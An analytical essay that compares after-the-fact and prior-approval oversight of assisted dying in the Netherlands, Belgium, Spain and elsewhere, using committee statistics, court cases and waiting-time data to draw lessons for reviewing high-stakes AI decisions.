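# Reviewing high-stakes AI decisions before or after they take effect: evidence from assisted dying

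## Two ways to check a decision that cannot be undone

Retrospective review, or *ex post* review, means checking a decision after someone has carried it out. Prior approval, or *ex ante* approval, means that nobody may carry out a decision until someone who did not make it has authorised it. Decisions that artificial intelligence (AI) systems make or propose now raise the choice between the two, which matters most when nobody can reverse the outcome. Assisted dying offers unusually direct evidence, because the countries that allow it check it in different ways and some have measured the results. The term covers ending a patient's life at the patient's request, whether a clinician gives the drug (euthanasia) or the patient takes it (assisted suicide). The evidence about checking is useful whether or not assisted dying should be legal.

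The Netherlands relies on review after the patient has died, when the decision can no longer be reversed. The doctor who ended the patient's life reports the death to a municipal coroner, who forwards the case to a regional committee of lawyers, doctors and ethicists. The Nuffield Trust, a British health think tank that takes no side on legalisation, singles out the Dutch system for its emphasis on this stage. In 2025 the committees received 10,341 reports and judged that the doctor had not acted with due care in seven of them, according to the Dutch Ministry of Health, Welfare and Sport (2026).

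Spain uses prior approval, which means a regional committee set up by the government must agree before anyone may help the patient die (Sean Riley, *The New Gatekeepers*, 2025). *Models of oversight systems to regulate assisted dying* (Haitink and Jackson, 2025) divides the world's systems into those where a body reviews reported deaths to find breaches of the rules and those where patients must first obtain permission.

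A retrospective system still has checks before the death. The Nuffield Trust separates "assessment", in which clinicians decide whether a patient qualifies, from "review", in which a specialised body checks that they followed the law. In the Netherlands, Belgium and Canada, two clinicians take part in each assessment, but no outside body can refuse the request before the patient dies.

### What the approval covers, and who decides

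Case-level approval is prior approval of each individual decision, as in Spain. System-level approval is prior approval of a decision-making system as a whole, after which its individual decisions need no further permission. For example, a regulator might test a program that reads X-rays and then let hospitals use it on every patient, with no outside review of individual readings. The closest equivalent in assisted dying is the Australian rule that doctors must complete special training before they can provide the service, which vets the doctors rather than their individual decisions. So when a Spanish committee catches a bad case by reading the patient's file, that is little evidence of whether a one-off test of software would have caught it.

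It also matters whether a person or the AI system takes the decision. In an AI-made decision, no person intervenes, as when a program blocks a bank card by itself. In an AI-recommended decision, an AI system proposes the outcome and a person formally takes the decision, as when a program marks a benefit claim as suspect and an official then refuses or pays it. A US federal statute, quoted in a Congressional Research Service legal briefing, covers both kinds by defining AI as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions".

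That official makes the decision, so the official's signature does not count as prior approval by someone outside it. The official's role is closer to the treating doctor's than to the Spanish committee's.

### Why assisted dying is a useful test

The first reason is that nobody can reverse the outcome. Retrospective review therefore cannot help the patient whose case is reviewed, only patients in later cases. White's *Holistic approaches to regulation of voluntary assisted dying* describes how that could work. Oversight bodies collect information, publish standards and respond to breaches, with measures ranging from explaining to a doctor what to do differently to recommending prosecution. The Dutch Regional Euthanasia Review Committees, for example, publish a Euthanasia Code, most recently on 1 January 2026, so that doctors know in advance how the committees interpret the law. This approach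 depends on doctors behaving differently because they expect a review. Prior approval can prevent a mistaken death, but it makes dying patients wait longer.

The criteria also call for expert judgement. Dutch criminal law still prohibits euthanasia, as an older code from the Regional Euthanasia Review Committees explains, and exempts only a physician who has met every one of the due care criteria and notified the municipal pathologist (the coroner of the Nuffield Trust's account). There are six. The physician must:

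1. be satisfied that the patient is asking freely and has thought the request through;
2. be satisfied that the patient is suffering unbearably, with no prospect of improvement;
3. inform the patient about their situation and prognosis;
4. conclude, together with the patient, that there is no reasonable alternative;
5. have at least one independent colleague see the patient and report in writing on whether the case meets the criteria;
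6. exercise due medical care in ending the patient's life or assisting in the suicide.

A clerk could check the file to see whether a second physician saw the patient, but deciding whether the suffering was unbearable or an alternative reasonable takes judgement. The first two criteria require the doctor to "be satisfied" that the request is voluntary and the suffering unbearable, so a reviewer has to ask whether the doctor had good grounds for believing this, not whether it was true. Many consequential AI decisions also combine checkable steps with contestable judgements.

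Reviewers who examine a case after the death also cannot interview the patient, and they depend heavily on an account by the person whose conduct they are judging. In New Zealand, a three-person committee reviews clinicians' reports after each death. Two doctors who served on it found reports with basic information missing, including the diagnosis and prognosis. They said they "would not have known if someone had died wrongly", according to the Maxim Institute, a think tank critical of the law. A body that decides beforehand can at least ask for missing information and, in principle, talk to the patient.

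Retrospective review also misses patients whom doctors wrongly turned away, however good the files are, because the committee reads reports of deaths.

Some countries review assisted deaths beforehand and others afterwards, though their medicine is comparable. This allows an unusual comparison, but it falls well short of an experiment. New Zealand requires a terminal illness likely to cause death within six months, while the Netherlands sets no limit on life expectancy, so reviewers in the two countries see different cases as well as checking them at different stages. The Nuffield Trust found that countries strict about one safeguard are often relaxed about another, and that they cannot be ranked from strict to permissive. A difference in results between two countries may therefore have little to do with when the check happens.

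AI decisions differ from assisted-dying decisions in volume and speed. The Dutch committees' 10,341 reports come to about 28 a day for a whole country, and an automated system can make more decisions than that in seconds. New Zealand's law requires at least 48 hours between notice to the Registrar and the patient's death, whereas a program's decision may take effect at once, leaving no time for anyone to approve it first.

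The third difference is that software repeats its errors exactly. Doctors mostly make their own separate mistakes, though less so where a few of them handle most cases. In Canada in 2023, according to the Nuffield Trust, 89 practitioners (4% of the total) handled 64% of cases. If one of them misread a criterion, the mistake could recur in dozens of deaths. A program with the same fault would apply it to every matching case wherever it ran. The harm would be larger, but a reviewer who understood one such error would have a way to find the rest. These differences limit what assisted dying can show about reviewing AI decisions.

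### Who checks what, and when

The table below is based mainly on *A Comprehensive Descriptive Matrix for the Restrictiveness of International Assisted Dying Programs* (2026), an appendix to a *Harvard Law Review* note that cites the section of each statute. For Canada, it also draws on *Descriptions and Experiences with Medical Assistance in Dying Models Across Canada*, which found that some provincial and territorial oversight committees are independent of the assisted dying programme and others are part of it.

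| Jurisdiction | Before the death | After the death |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Treating doctor and an independent second doctor | Regional committee reviews every reported case |
| Belgium | Treating doctor and a second doctor | Federal commission reviews doctors' reports |
| Canada | Two doctors or nurse practitioners | Federal reporting; provincial and territorial oversight varies |
| Spain | Two doctors, then a regional committee must approve | Some retrospective review as well |
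| Colombia | A scientific committee of the doctor's peers must approve | Central reporting |
| New Zealand | Two doctors, then the Registrar checks procedure | Three-person committee reviews clinicians' reports |
| Victoria, South Australia | Two clinicians, then one government official must approve | Central monitoring |
| New South Wales | Two clinicians, then a state board must approve | Central monitoring |
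| Queensland, Western Australia | Two clinicians; outside review only if an eligible person applies | State board monitors cases |
| Tasmania | Listed like Queensland, but unconfirmed | Central monitoring |
| Australian Capital Territory | Two clinicians; no outside approval | Central monitoring |

Sources disagree about Australia. Riley says the whole country requires prior approval from state-run boards, though the criteria needing approval vary. The Nuffield Trust refers only to "some Australian states". *A Comprehensive Descriptive Matrix* finds a general requirement of prior approval only in Victoria, South Australia and New South Wales, and it is the better guide because it cites the statutes. Its entry for Tasmania is less certain, because it also notes that the Tasmanian Commission, the state's oversight body, can exempt a patient from the limit on life expectancy. For at least some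 patients there, an outside body therefore makes an important decision before the death.

"Prior approval" also covers different kinds of check. The Nuffield Trust describes the registrar or board in New Zealand, Spain and parts of Australia as considering "the entire case". But the matrix describes the New Zealand Registrar's check as a procedural review, which is much narrower than checking whether the doctors were right about the illness. In Victoria one official decides alone, while in Spain a committee decides. A finding about one of these systems does not necessarily apply to the others.

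### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political science has older terms for this kind of choice. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, divided the US Congress's oversight of federal agencies into two types. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of agency activities on its own initiative, to find and correct violations and to discourage others through its surveillance. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agency decisions, accuse an agency of violating Congress's goals and seek a remedy.

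The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) gives annual budget hearings as an example of a patrol. Its example of a fire alarm is from 2014, when news media and an inspector general reported long waits for care at veterans' hospitals and the deaths of veterans on the waiting lists. Congress then investigated and passed legislation.

Patrols are expensive. According to McCubbins and Schwartz, as summarized in Magazinnik's MIT lecture *The Bureaucracy*, legislators prefer alarms because interest groups then pay for the monitoring, and members of Congress can focus on the failures that voters care about and will credit them for fixing. If that is right, a legislature that holds few routine inspections is not necessarily neglecting its job.

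Riley applies the distinction between patrols and fire alarms to assisted dying. Prior approval is the patrol, with "proactive and direct monitoring of individual cases", and the older retrospective model is the fire alarm, which reacts only when a problem case arises. Riley's earlier article, *Watching the watchmen* (2022), described Spain, New Zealand and Colombia moving away from the retrospective approach of the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States. The newer systems aim for closer compliance with the law and better protection of vulnerable patients, but they risk excluding eligible patients and creating more paperwork for everyone.

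In 2025, Riley argued against sending each case to the High Court, as a British bill would have done at that stage. Riley's reasons were that there was little evidence that retrospective oversight is unsafe, and that there was evidence that safeguards already burden patients and doctors. The second reason is stronger than the first, because *Watching the watchmen* itself describes research on oversight as sparse, and a lack of evidence of harm is weak reassurance when few people have looked for harm.

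Assisted dying laws have shifted towards prior approval, but not uniformly. Victoria's law, in force from 2019, requires an official's prior approval, and the South Australian and New South Wales laws, which took effect in 2023, also require prior approval. The laws that took effect in Western Australia in 2021, Austria in 2022 and Queensland in 2023 have no general requirement for it.

Riley also uses the terms somewhat differently from McCubbins and Schwartz, mostly to distinguish when an inquiry takes place rather than who starts it. The Dutch committees review cases only after the death, but they examine every case that doctors report, without waiting for a complaint. In McCubbins and Schwartz's sense, that makes them a patrol, and a more thorough one than Congress's, which only samples.

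Assisted dying does have fire alarms, meaning checks that start when someone complains or asks for a review. An eligible person in Queensland or Western Australia can apply for a review of a decision, and the New Zealand Ministry of Health's *Registrar (Assisted Dying) Annual Report to the Minister of Health* (2026) includes tables of complaints and the action taken on them. A patient whom doctors wrongly refuse can object, but if doctors wrongly accept a patient who then dies, the person who knew most about what happened cannot complain. The check then depends on relatives or colleagues, who may have seen only part of it.

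Review after the death has a different weakness, because it covers only the deaths that doctors report. Belgium's Federal Commission for the Control and Evaluation of Euthanasia counted 4,486 registration documents for 2025. *How does regulation influence euthanasia practice in Belgium*, a study of the views of doctors and nurses, concluded that reporting depends on doctors' good faith, since the commission cannot force them to report.

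## How a committee reviews a case afterwards

One case shows how Dutch review works. It comes from *Vierde evaluatie Wet toetsing levensbeëindiging op verzoek en hulp bij zelfdoding* (Van der Heide, Legemaate, Onwuteaka-Philipsen and colleagues, 2023), the fourth official evaluation of the Dutch law, which covers 2017 to 2022. A man with early dementia asked for euthanasia. The independent second doctor, called the consultant, visited him and doubted that he could make the decision. The man had trouble putting his request into words and did not understand why the consultant had come, although he knew that he would die after an injection. The consultant advised getting another opinion. A geriatrician then saw the man, who denied having dementia but could explain that he had lost his grip on his life and said several times that he wanted to die. His doctor then went ahead with euthanasia.

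The doctor then reported the death to the coroner, and the file went to a review committee. According to the Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie's *Jaarverslag 2025*, the committees' annual report, a file mainly consists of:

- the doctor's own report, which answers the questions on a standard form;
- the consultant's report;
- parts of the medical record, such as specialists' letters;
- the patient's written request, if there is one;
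- a statement from the coroner.

A doctor who had not been treating the patient must add notes of their conversations with the patient about the request. The doctor whose conduct the committee is judging supplies everything in the file except the coroner's statement.

Three people judge each case: a doctor, an ethicist and a lawyer, who chairs. They belong to five regional committees, which had 54 members in total at the end of 2025. The ministers of health and justice appoint the members for four years, renewable once, but may not influence their verdicts. The committees judged more than 11,200 reports in 2025. Three members read each report, which works out at over 600 files per member, or about 12 a week. Nearly all the members and secretaries who answered a survey for the evaluation said they managed to read their files carefully, though some said this took longer than the time allotted.

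### Sorting the files

A staff lawyer serving as a committee secretary sorts each file as straightforward (in the Dutch term, "not raising questions") or non-straightforward before the three members see it. The members read a straightforward file separately in a secure online system, where they can message one another, and do not meet. If they agree that it raises no questions, the doctor gets a short letter confirming that all the criteria were met, without discussing the details. The committee meets in person about a non-straightforward file and often writes out its reasons on the points that caused doubt.

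Some files go to a meeting automatically. They include cases where the request arises at least partly from a psychiatric disorder, cases where the patient is a minor or has advanced dementia, and reports from travelling doctors who do not work for the Euthanasia Expertise Centre, which takes on many requests that other doctors find too complex. Other files go to a meeting because the secretary doubts whether one of the criteria was met or because information is missing.

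The secretaries classed 80% of reports as straightforward in 2017, 95.9% in 2022 and 95.29% in 2025. The committees changed the sorting rules during this period, so the rise does not show that the reports themselves had fewer problems. Until mid-2019, for example, every case of early dementia counted as non-straightforward. Since then, committees have been able to review such a case online if nobody doubts the patient's capacity to decide. Van der Heide and colleagues recommended that the committees publish the checklist their secretaries use.

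The secretary's choice is only advice, and any member with questions about a straightforward file can have it moved to a meeting. This happened 65 times in 2025, to less than 1% of the files first sorted as straightforward. So for most reports, the secretary's initial choice also determines how closely the file is reviewed.

### What the committee decides

The committees check three of the six due care criteria as matters of fact: whether the doctor informed the patient, consulted an independent colleague and carried out the euthanasia with due medical care. The other three criteria (the request, the suffering and the lack of a reasonable alternative) depend on the doctor's conviction. For these, the committees consider how the doctor investigated the facts and explained the decision, and whether the conviction was reasonable.

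The committee issued a written verdict on the case of the man with early dementia. It noted that his doctor had disagreed with the first consultant, had followed the advice to bring in a geriatrician and had also consulted an independent specialist in elderly care. It concluded that the doctor could be satisfied that the request was voluntary and well considered. In what appears to be the same case, the first consultant had also doubted that the suffering was unbearable, and the committee answered that doubt in much the same way. The committee left the judgement of whether the man was able to decide to the doctor, and found that the doctor had taken enough care in making it.

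Committees can ask doctors for more information than the file contains, but they seldom do so formally. In 2025 they asked for a written explanation in 18 cases and invited doctors to a meeting in 23, according to the *Jaarverslag 2025*. They usually settle simple factual questions by phone or email. Before making an adverse finding, a committee must offer the doctor an interview and a chance to comment on the record of it. It must also post its draft verdict and the file in an online forum, where members and secretaries from all five regions can respond. Twenty-five cases went through that forum in 2025, including every one that ended in an adverse finding.

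The law gives the committees six weeks to reach a verdict, which they can extend once by another six. In 2025 a verdict took 37 days on average. The average fell from 42 days in the first half of the year, when the committees were still clearing a backlog from a staff shortage in 2024, to 32 days in the second half. To catch up, they cancelled for two months all the meetings where they review cases more closely, so that the secretaries could concentrate on sorting.

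### One adverse finding in a thousand

From 2017 to 2022 the committees reached an adverse finding in 44 of 42,396 cases, or about one in a thousand. In 2025 they reached seven adverse findings, or about one for every 1,600 cases they judged. The health minister's letter to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate, gives the seven findings alongside the 10,341 reports received that year, but the two figures cover different sets of cases. Two of the seven cases were reported in 2024, and the committees judged over 900 more reports in 2025 than they received.

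Van der Heide and colleagues counted how often the doctors had failed to meet each criterion. Some doctors failed to meet more than one, so the columns add up to more than the number of cases.

| Criterion not met | 2007–2011 | 2012–2016 | 2017–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, well-considered request | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Unbearable suffering without prospect of improvement | 3 | 8 | 14 |
| Informing the patient | 0 | 2 | 1 |
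| No reasonable alternative | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| Independent consultation | 15 | 11 | 15 |
| Due medical care | 17 | 14 | 13 |
| **Cases with an adverse finding** | **35** | **33** | **44** |

Many of these failures need little interpretation. One consultant, who had coronavirus symptoms, spoke to the patient only by phone, although the law requires the consultant to see the patient. Other consultants were partners or registered patients at the reporting doctor's practice.

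The committees were still mostly faulting a missing step, although the table seems to show them becoming readier to question the request and the suffering, which are the core of the law. In six of the ten findings about the request, the doctor had failed to ask an independent expert whether a patient with a psychiatric disorder had the capacity to decide. Similarly, most of the findings that the suffering was not shown to be without prospect of improvement were made because an independent psychiatrist's opinion was missing.

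One exception is a 2017 case in which a patient with reduced consciousness nodded and squeezed the doctor's hand when asked if she wanted euthanasia. Her family said she had signed a written request, but nobody could find it. The committee ruled that nods and squeezes were not enough because nobody had agreed in advance what they would mean.

Five of the 13 findings in 2022 concerned the request and five the suffering, and the evaluators wondered if a trend was starting. The seven findings in 2025 do not look like part of one, though they are too few to be sure. Five of them concerned medical care. In three, the procedure ran into trouble and the doctor did not respond as the professional guideline requires. In the other two, the doctor did not give the drugs personally, which the rules require. In the sixth case, the doctor who was to carry out the euthanasia sat in on the consultant's conversation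 with the patient, and in the seventh, the doctor had not consulted an independent psychiatrist.

The doctor first gives a drug that induces a coma and then one that relaxes the muscles, including those used for breathing. If the first drug has not worked properly or is wearing off, the patient may feel suffocated and be unable to signal it. The committees saw doctors give more of the second drug without starting the procedure again, so they set a fixed limit. Since 1 July 2025, a gap of 30 minutes or more between the first drug and the last dose of the second has counted as a failure of due medical care. A reviewer can check this gap from the times in the file.

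### Careful doctors or lenient reviewers

A rate of one in a thousand could mean that Dutch doctors nearly always follow the rules, or that the committees miss or excuse most breaches. The rate alone doesn't show which is true, because it depends on two unknowns: how often doctors break the rules, and how often a committee notices and objects when they do. The committees would report the same rate if doctors broke the rules in one case in a thousand and the committees caught every breach, or if doctors broke them in one case in a hundred and the committees caught a tenth of the breaches.

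There are good reasons to expect few breaches. A consultant has usually visited the patient and given a written opinion on the first four criteria before the death. Doctors know that a committee will read the file, and the Euthanasia Code sets out what the committee will look for. Doctors also turn many patients down. The committees' annual report suggests that refusals may be more common than euthanasia, so most doubtful requests may never reach a committee.

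The best-known argument on the other side comes from David Miller and Scott Kim, bioethics researchers at the US National Institutes of Health, who analysed 33 cases from 2012 to 2016 in which the committees had reached an adverse finding. BioEdge's *New study casts doubt on effectiveness of euthanasia regulation in the Netherlands* reports that 22 of the 33 doctors had failed only the procedural criteria, which are independent consultation and due medical care. The medical failures included the wrong drug, too low a dose, an injection into muscle instead of a vein, and drugs given in the wrong order. Even when a finding concerned the suffering or the request, the committee generally asked whether the doctor had been thorough enough, for example by consulting a specialist, and did not decide whether the patient should have received euthanasia. Miller and Kim called this a "trust-based system"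 that relies on doctors' thoroughness and professionalism, and saw it as a way of coping with criteria that the law deliberately leaves open.

The study examined only cases in which the committees had objected, so it can describe what committees object to but not count the breaches they missed. Doctors who were sound on the substance but sometimes careless about the steps would also produce a high share of procedural failures. The study does establish that the committees review the process by which a doctor reached a decision, which matches the committees' own account of their standard.

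Van der Heide and colleagues found something similar when they read 75 files on patients with dementia, psychiatric disorders or an accumulation of old-age conditions, along with any messages committee members had exchanged about them. The committees accepted the judgment of the doctor, the consultant and any extra expert when they agreed, and put great effort into weighing the competing views when they didn't. Much depended on whether the doctor had considered the criteria carefully and had explained in the report, clearly and preferably at length, why the case met them.

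This kind of review rewards good writing as well as good reasoning, though having to write the reasons down may improve the decision. One doctor whom the evaluators interviewed, a specialist in elderly care, called the review a paper exercise ("If I write nothing down, it doesn't exist") and valued the consultant's opinion more than the committee's. Another, a family doctor, said that committees test only the form, since nobody else can be present at the conversations between doctor and patient. All 15 interviewees nevertheless found the system useful.

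In 2025 the committees noticed that consultants regularly failed to speak to patients alone. This matters because a patient may not talk freely in front of relatives or the doctor who is to carry out the euthanasia. That doctor had been in the room in several cases, but only one of those cases ended in an adverse finding. The committees raised the problem with the consultants' organisation, covered it in training sessions and had it put in a newsletter. A critic could call this response lenient, though it may also protect more future patients than a few extra adverse findings would. The committees could see the pattern only because they read files from the whole country.

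Members report some disagreement with committee decisions. Of the 52 members and secretaries who answered the question, 18 said that committees sometimes approved a case in which they would have found a breach, and 17 said that committees sometimes found a breach where they would have approved the case. They said such cases were very few and mostly involved procedural requirements. Disagreements in both directions do not suggest that committees are generally lenient, but a blind spot that members share would not show up as disagreement.

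Better evidence would be fairly easy to collect. Independent reviewers could reread a random sample of straightforward files without knowing the verdicts. If they read 300 and found no missed breach, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of straightforward files contained a breach visible on paper. The evaluators' 75 files don't provide this evidence, because the evaluators were studying how committees interpreted the criteria and did not judge the cases again. The committees could also slip invented files with known faults into the ordinary workload and count how many their members caught, which would measure the second unknown directly.

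Neither test would detect a well-written report that is untrue. To find one, someone would have to compare a sample of files with the full medical records and with what consultants, nurses and relatives remember. The lenient reading is more plausible on this point, because a committee that relies on the doctor's account and does not investigate the facts itself has little chance of catching a false one. The number of false accounts is unknown and may be very small.

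### Belgium's anonymous form

Belgian reviewers get even less information. Doctors send a registration document to the Federal Commission for the Control and Evaluation of Euthanasia, and the 2002 Act on Euthanasia divided this document into two parts. One named the patient and the doctors, and stayed sealed unless the commission voted to open it. The other described the case without names, and the commission could approve a euthanasia based on that part alone.

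Anonymity may make doctors more willing to report, and it keeps a colleague's reputation from influencing the verdict. It also hides conflicts of interest, a problem that brought the system before the European Court of Human Rights in *Mortier v. Belgium* (2022). *Euthanasia of a person with a psychiatric disorder…* (De Hert, Loos and Van Assche, 2022), a commentary on the ruling, describes a 64-year-old woman who had suffered from depression since adolescence and also had a personality disorder. In September 2011 she asked a doctor, whom the article calls Professor D., for euthanasia. He and two independent psychiatrists agreed that she was competent and that nothing could relieve her suffering. He ended her life in April 2012, and two months later the commission, which he co-chaired, found that the case met all the criteria.

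Her son learned of the euthanasia only afterwards. He tried several times, without success, to get her medical file and the registration document. In 2014 he complained to the public prosecutor and the Belgian Medical Council. The prosecutor dismissed the complaint in 2017 for lack of evidence, and that year the son applied to the court in Strasbourg. In 2019 the authorities reopened the case and appointed a medical expert. The expert also concluded that Professor D. had met the criteria, and the criminal proceedings ended.

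The Strasbourg court rejected most of the son's case. He argued that Belgium had failed to protect his mother's right to life under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges replied that a state may permit euthanasia if its law:

- defines clearly who may ask for it;
- has a procedure that can guarantee the request is voluntary;
- gives extra protection to vulnerable people;
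- sets out precisely what the people assessing a request must decide.

The court found that Belgian law did all of this and that the doctors had followed it. The son also claimed that leaving him out had violated his right to family life under Article 8. The court rejected this claim too, because his mother had refused contact with her children each time the doctors suggested it, and the doctors owed her confidentiality.

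He won his complaint about the review. A commission member who recognised his own case in the anonymous part could stay silent and vote on it, so only Professor D. could decide whether he should step aside. The court held that this arrangement failed to ensure the commission's independence and violated Article 2. It did not need to find the commission's verdict wrong, and the later medical expert had agreed with that verdict. A review that isn't independent can fail as a safeguard even when its verdict is right, because people outside it have no good reason to trust the result.

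Naming the doctors in reports, as the Dutch do, looks like a simple remedy. If a committee member took part in a case, the other members will see it and expect that person to withdraw. De Hert, Loos and Van Assche recommended that Belgium do the same and wrote that the ruling would oblige its legislature to amend the procedure. The commission itself said that only ending anonymity would fix the problem. But the Federal Commission for the Control and Evaluation of Euthanasia (2025) announced no such change when it presented its report on 2022 and 2023. It prioritised more staff, better pay for members and digital processing, and said its current resources were insufficient for the growing number of cases.

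In those two years the commission received 6,389 registration documents and sent none to the public prosecutor. It regards this as proof that health professionals comply with the law, but careful practice is only one possible explanation. Dutch committees must refer every adverse finding to prosecutors, and at their rate for 2017 to 2022, the same number of cases would have led to six or seven referrals. The difference is too large to be due to chance. Either Belgian doctors are more careful than Dutch ones, or the commission objects less readily or sees less of what happens.

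The rules themselves may explain part of the difference, because a reviewer will find it harder to object where the standard is vague. *How does regulation influence euthanasia practice in Belgium* found that some of the 14 doctors and six nurses interviewed wanted the law to define what makes a consulted doctor independent. Dutch committees often fault doctors on that point.

An earlier Belgian case shows how much a form can leave out. In April 2010 a 38-year-old woman with borderline personality disorder, autism or both died by euthanasia, and the commission approved the case unanimously. Her family complained that her disorder was not incurable, because nobody had begun treating one of the diagnoses the doctors relied on. Three doctors stood trial for murder by poisoning in January 2020, as De Hert, Thys and colleagues (2023) recount in *Media coverage of Belgium's first criminal case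 concerning euthanasia for psychiatric patients*. The court acquitted all three, but Belgium's highest court later ruled that it had not given sufficient reasons for acquitting the doctor who carried out the euthanasia. The trial court acquitted the woman's family doctor, one of the three who had approved the procedure, because it considered that he had not fully realised he was taking part in a euthanasia.

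## How a case is approved beforehand

In both of the disputed Belgian cases, the commission first read about the patient after she had died. In Spain, a doctor and a lawyer from a regional commission would have read the file while she was alive, and could have stopped the procedure or gone to talk to her. This chance to intervene is the main attraction of prior approval. Spain is also a good place to study its drawbacks, because the Health Ministry publishes how many patients die while waiting and at which stage.

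### Two doctors, then a doctor and a lawyer

Spain's euthanasia law, which appears in BOE (2021), the official gazette, took effect in June 2021. It covers adults with a serious and incurable illness, or with a serious, chronic and disabling condition, who suffer constantly and intolerably. A request normally goes through these steps, with the limits in calendar days unless stated otherwise:

1. The patient makes a first request in writing. Within two days the treating doctor checks the basic conditions and starts discussing the diagnosis, the possible treatments and palliative care. A doctor who refuses must do so within ten days of the request, in writing and with reasons.
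2. The patient makes a second request at least 15 days after the first. The doctor may shorten this gap if the patient is about to lose the capacity to consent.
3. The doctor goes over any remaining doubts with the patient, who then has at least 24 hours before confirming the decision and signing a consent form.
4. A second doctor, from a different team and trained in the patient's illness, reads the medical record, examines the patient and reports within ten days of the second request.
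5. The treating doctor notifies the president of the regional Guarantee and Evaluation Commission within three working days. The president then has two days to pick two members, a doctor and a lawyer.
6. The pair has seven days to verify that the case meets the legal conditions. They may read the medical record and interview the patient and the medical team.
7. If both agree to approve, their report is the authorisation. If they disagree, the full commission decides within 20 days.

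Each commission has at least seven members, including doctors, nurses and lawyers. The pair may interview the patient but doesn't have to, so an approval can be based on documents alone, as a Dutch verdict is.

If either doctor or the pair refuses a request, the patient can appeal to the commission, which has 20 days to rule. The pair's two members cannot take part in an appeal against their own refusal. If the commission doesn't answer in time, the patient can treat the silence as a refusal and go to the administrative courts, which handle these cases under a special procedure for fundamental rights. When an appeal succeeds, the hospital or health centre has seven days to provide the euthanasia through another doctor or an outside team.

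A treating doctor who refuses a request must also send the commission the reasons, even if the patient doesn't appeal. Unlike the Dutch committees, the Spanish commissions therefore learn about patients whom doctors turned away.

Spain checks again after the death. The doctor sends the commission a named document and an anonymous one, much as in Belgium, and the commission has two months to verify that everyone followed the procedure. This second check is not fully independent, because the same commission approved the case.

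### Approvals, refusals and deaths while waiting

Europa Press' *Un total de 574 personas recibieron la prestación de ayuda para morir* (2026) reports the figures for 2025 that the ministry published on 18 November 2026. People made 1,284 requests in 2025, 30.6% more than in 2024, and 1,219 cases ended, some of them from earlier years. The table compares the cases that ended in 2025 with those that ended in 2024, taken from the Spanish Ministry of Health's *2024 Annual Report on the Provision of Aid in Dying* (2025).

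| How the case ended | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted death | 426 (46%) | 574 (47%) |
| Patient died first | 308 (33%) | 382 (31%) |
| Refusal | 141 (15%) | 165 (14%) |
| Patient withdrew | 54 (6%) | 98 (8%) |
| **All cases** | **929** | **1,219** |

The ministry has since revised the number of assisted deaths in 2024 to 423. In 2025 the commissions approved 683 cases, and 76 of those patients then chose to postpone.

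Doctors and commissions gave 188 unfavourable opinions in 2025. Patients appealed against 72 of them and won 20 of those appeals. Two patients went on to the administrative courts and lost, according to Chiappe (2026), in *More than 500 people in Spain died through euthanasia in 2025*.

The median time from first request to decision was 39 days and the mean was 46.5. The ministry puts the legal maximum at around 30 to 40 days, so a large share of cases exceeded it, although the averages include some cases that went to appeal. The median time from first request to assisted death was 57 days and the mean was 72.4. The law sets no deadline between approval and death, because the patient and doctor choose the date together.

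Nearly a third of the patients died before they could have the procedure. Chiappe reports that a quarter of those who died already had approval, so roughly 285 died without a decision. The report on 2024 breaks down the deaths and refusals by stage.

| Stage, 2024 | Cases that reached it | Refusals | Deaths while waiting for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating doctor's report | 776 | 96 (12.4%) | 115 |
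| Second doctor's report | 609 | 40 (6.6%) | 65 |
| Commission's decision | 529 | 21 (4.0%) | 45 |
| Procedure, after approval | 508 | – | 83 |

The refusals add up to 157, more than the 141 in the first table, because some patients won on appeal.

Prior approval accounts for only part of the delay. The commission's stage took a median of ten days out of 41, and more than half of the patients who died waiting did so before the second doctor had reported, when the outside check had not yet begun. Dutch patients also have to wait for two doctors, so the fairest estimate of the outside check's effect starts from the 45 people, about 5% of all cases, who died between the second doctor's report and the commission's decision. Some of the 83 who died after approval might also have had an assisted death if approval had come ten days sooner, though others had postponed or were no longer in a hurry.

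In the same year the commissions refused 21 cases, so for each refusal, about two patients died while waiting for a decision. Whether that tradeoff is acceptable depends on how many of the 21 refusals were right, and on how much worse it is to end a life wrongly than to deny someone the death they asked for. The figures don't answer either question.

The delay affects cancer patients most. In 127 of the 276 cancer cases that ended in 2024, the patient died of the disease first, compared with 48 of the 302 neurological cases. Half of all patients who died waiting died within 27 days of their first request, too soon for most requests to have completed the procedure even if everyone had met the deadlines. Doctors shortened the 15-day gap between requests in 117 cases, but the law allows this only when the patient is about to lose the capacity to consent, and a patient close to death can still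 be lucid.

### The same law in different regions

Spain's regions apply the same law through separate commissions and health services, and their request rates differ widely. *Asturias registró 29 solicitudes de eutanasia en 2025* (Novo Castiñeiras, 2026) reports 73.6 requests per million adults in Catalonia in 2025 and 10.8 in the Valencian Community. This sevenfold gap is too large for differences in illness to explain. Public awareness and how easily patients can find a willing doctor probably account for part of it, but the ministry's data do not separate the two.

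Refusal rates also vary by region. In 2024, 8.6% of cases in Catalonia and 9.3% in the Basque Country ended in refusal at any stage, compared with 26.4% in Andalusia and 29.0% in the Valencian Community. Regions with many requests tend to refuse a smaller share of them. Their doctors may have learned which patients qualify and how to prepare a file, or they may have become more lenient. Either way, a patient's chances of approval seem to depend partly on where they live, which can't be seen from a single national refusal rate.

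Decision times do not fully explain the regional differences in how many patients die waiting. The median time to a decision in 2024 was 30 days in the Basque Country, 45.5 in Catalonia and 62 in Andalusia. The share of patients who died waiting was 24% in the Basque Country and 42% in Catalonia, but only 28% in Andalusia, where decisions took longest. Patients in some regions may be closer to death when they apply. The medians also leave out everyone who died before getting a decision.

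A region can shorten the process even as requests rise. In the Basque Country, requests rose by 61% in 2025 while the average length of the process fell to 39.4 days, according to Orain's *Euthanasia claims in the Basque Country have increased by 61%* (2026). Even so, 31 people there died before the process ended. In Asturias, a much smaller region, 14 of the 29 cases that closed in 2025 ended with the patient's death, compared with 16 of 34 in 2024.

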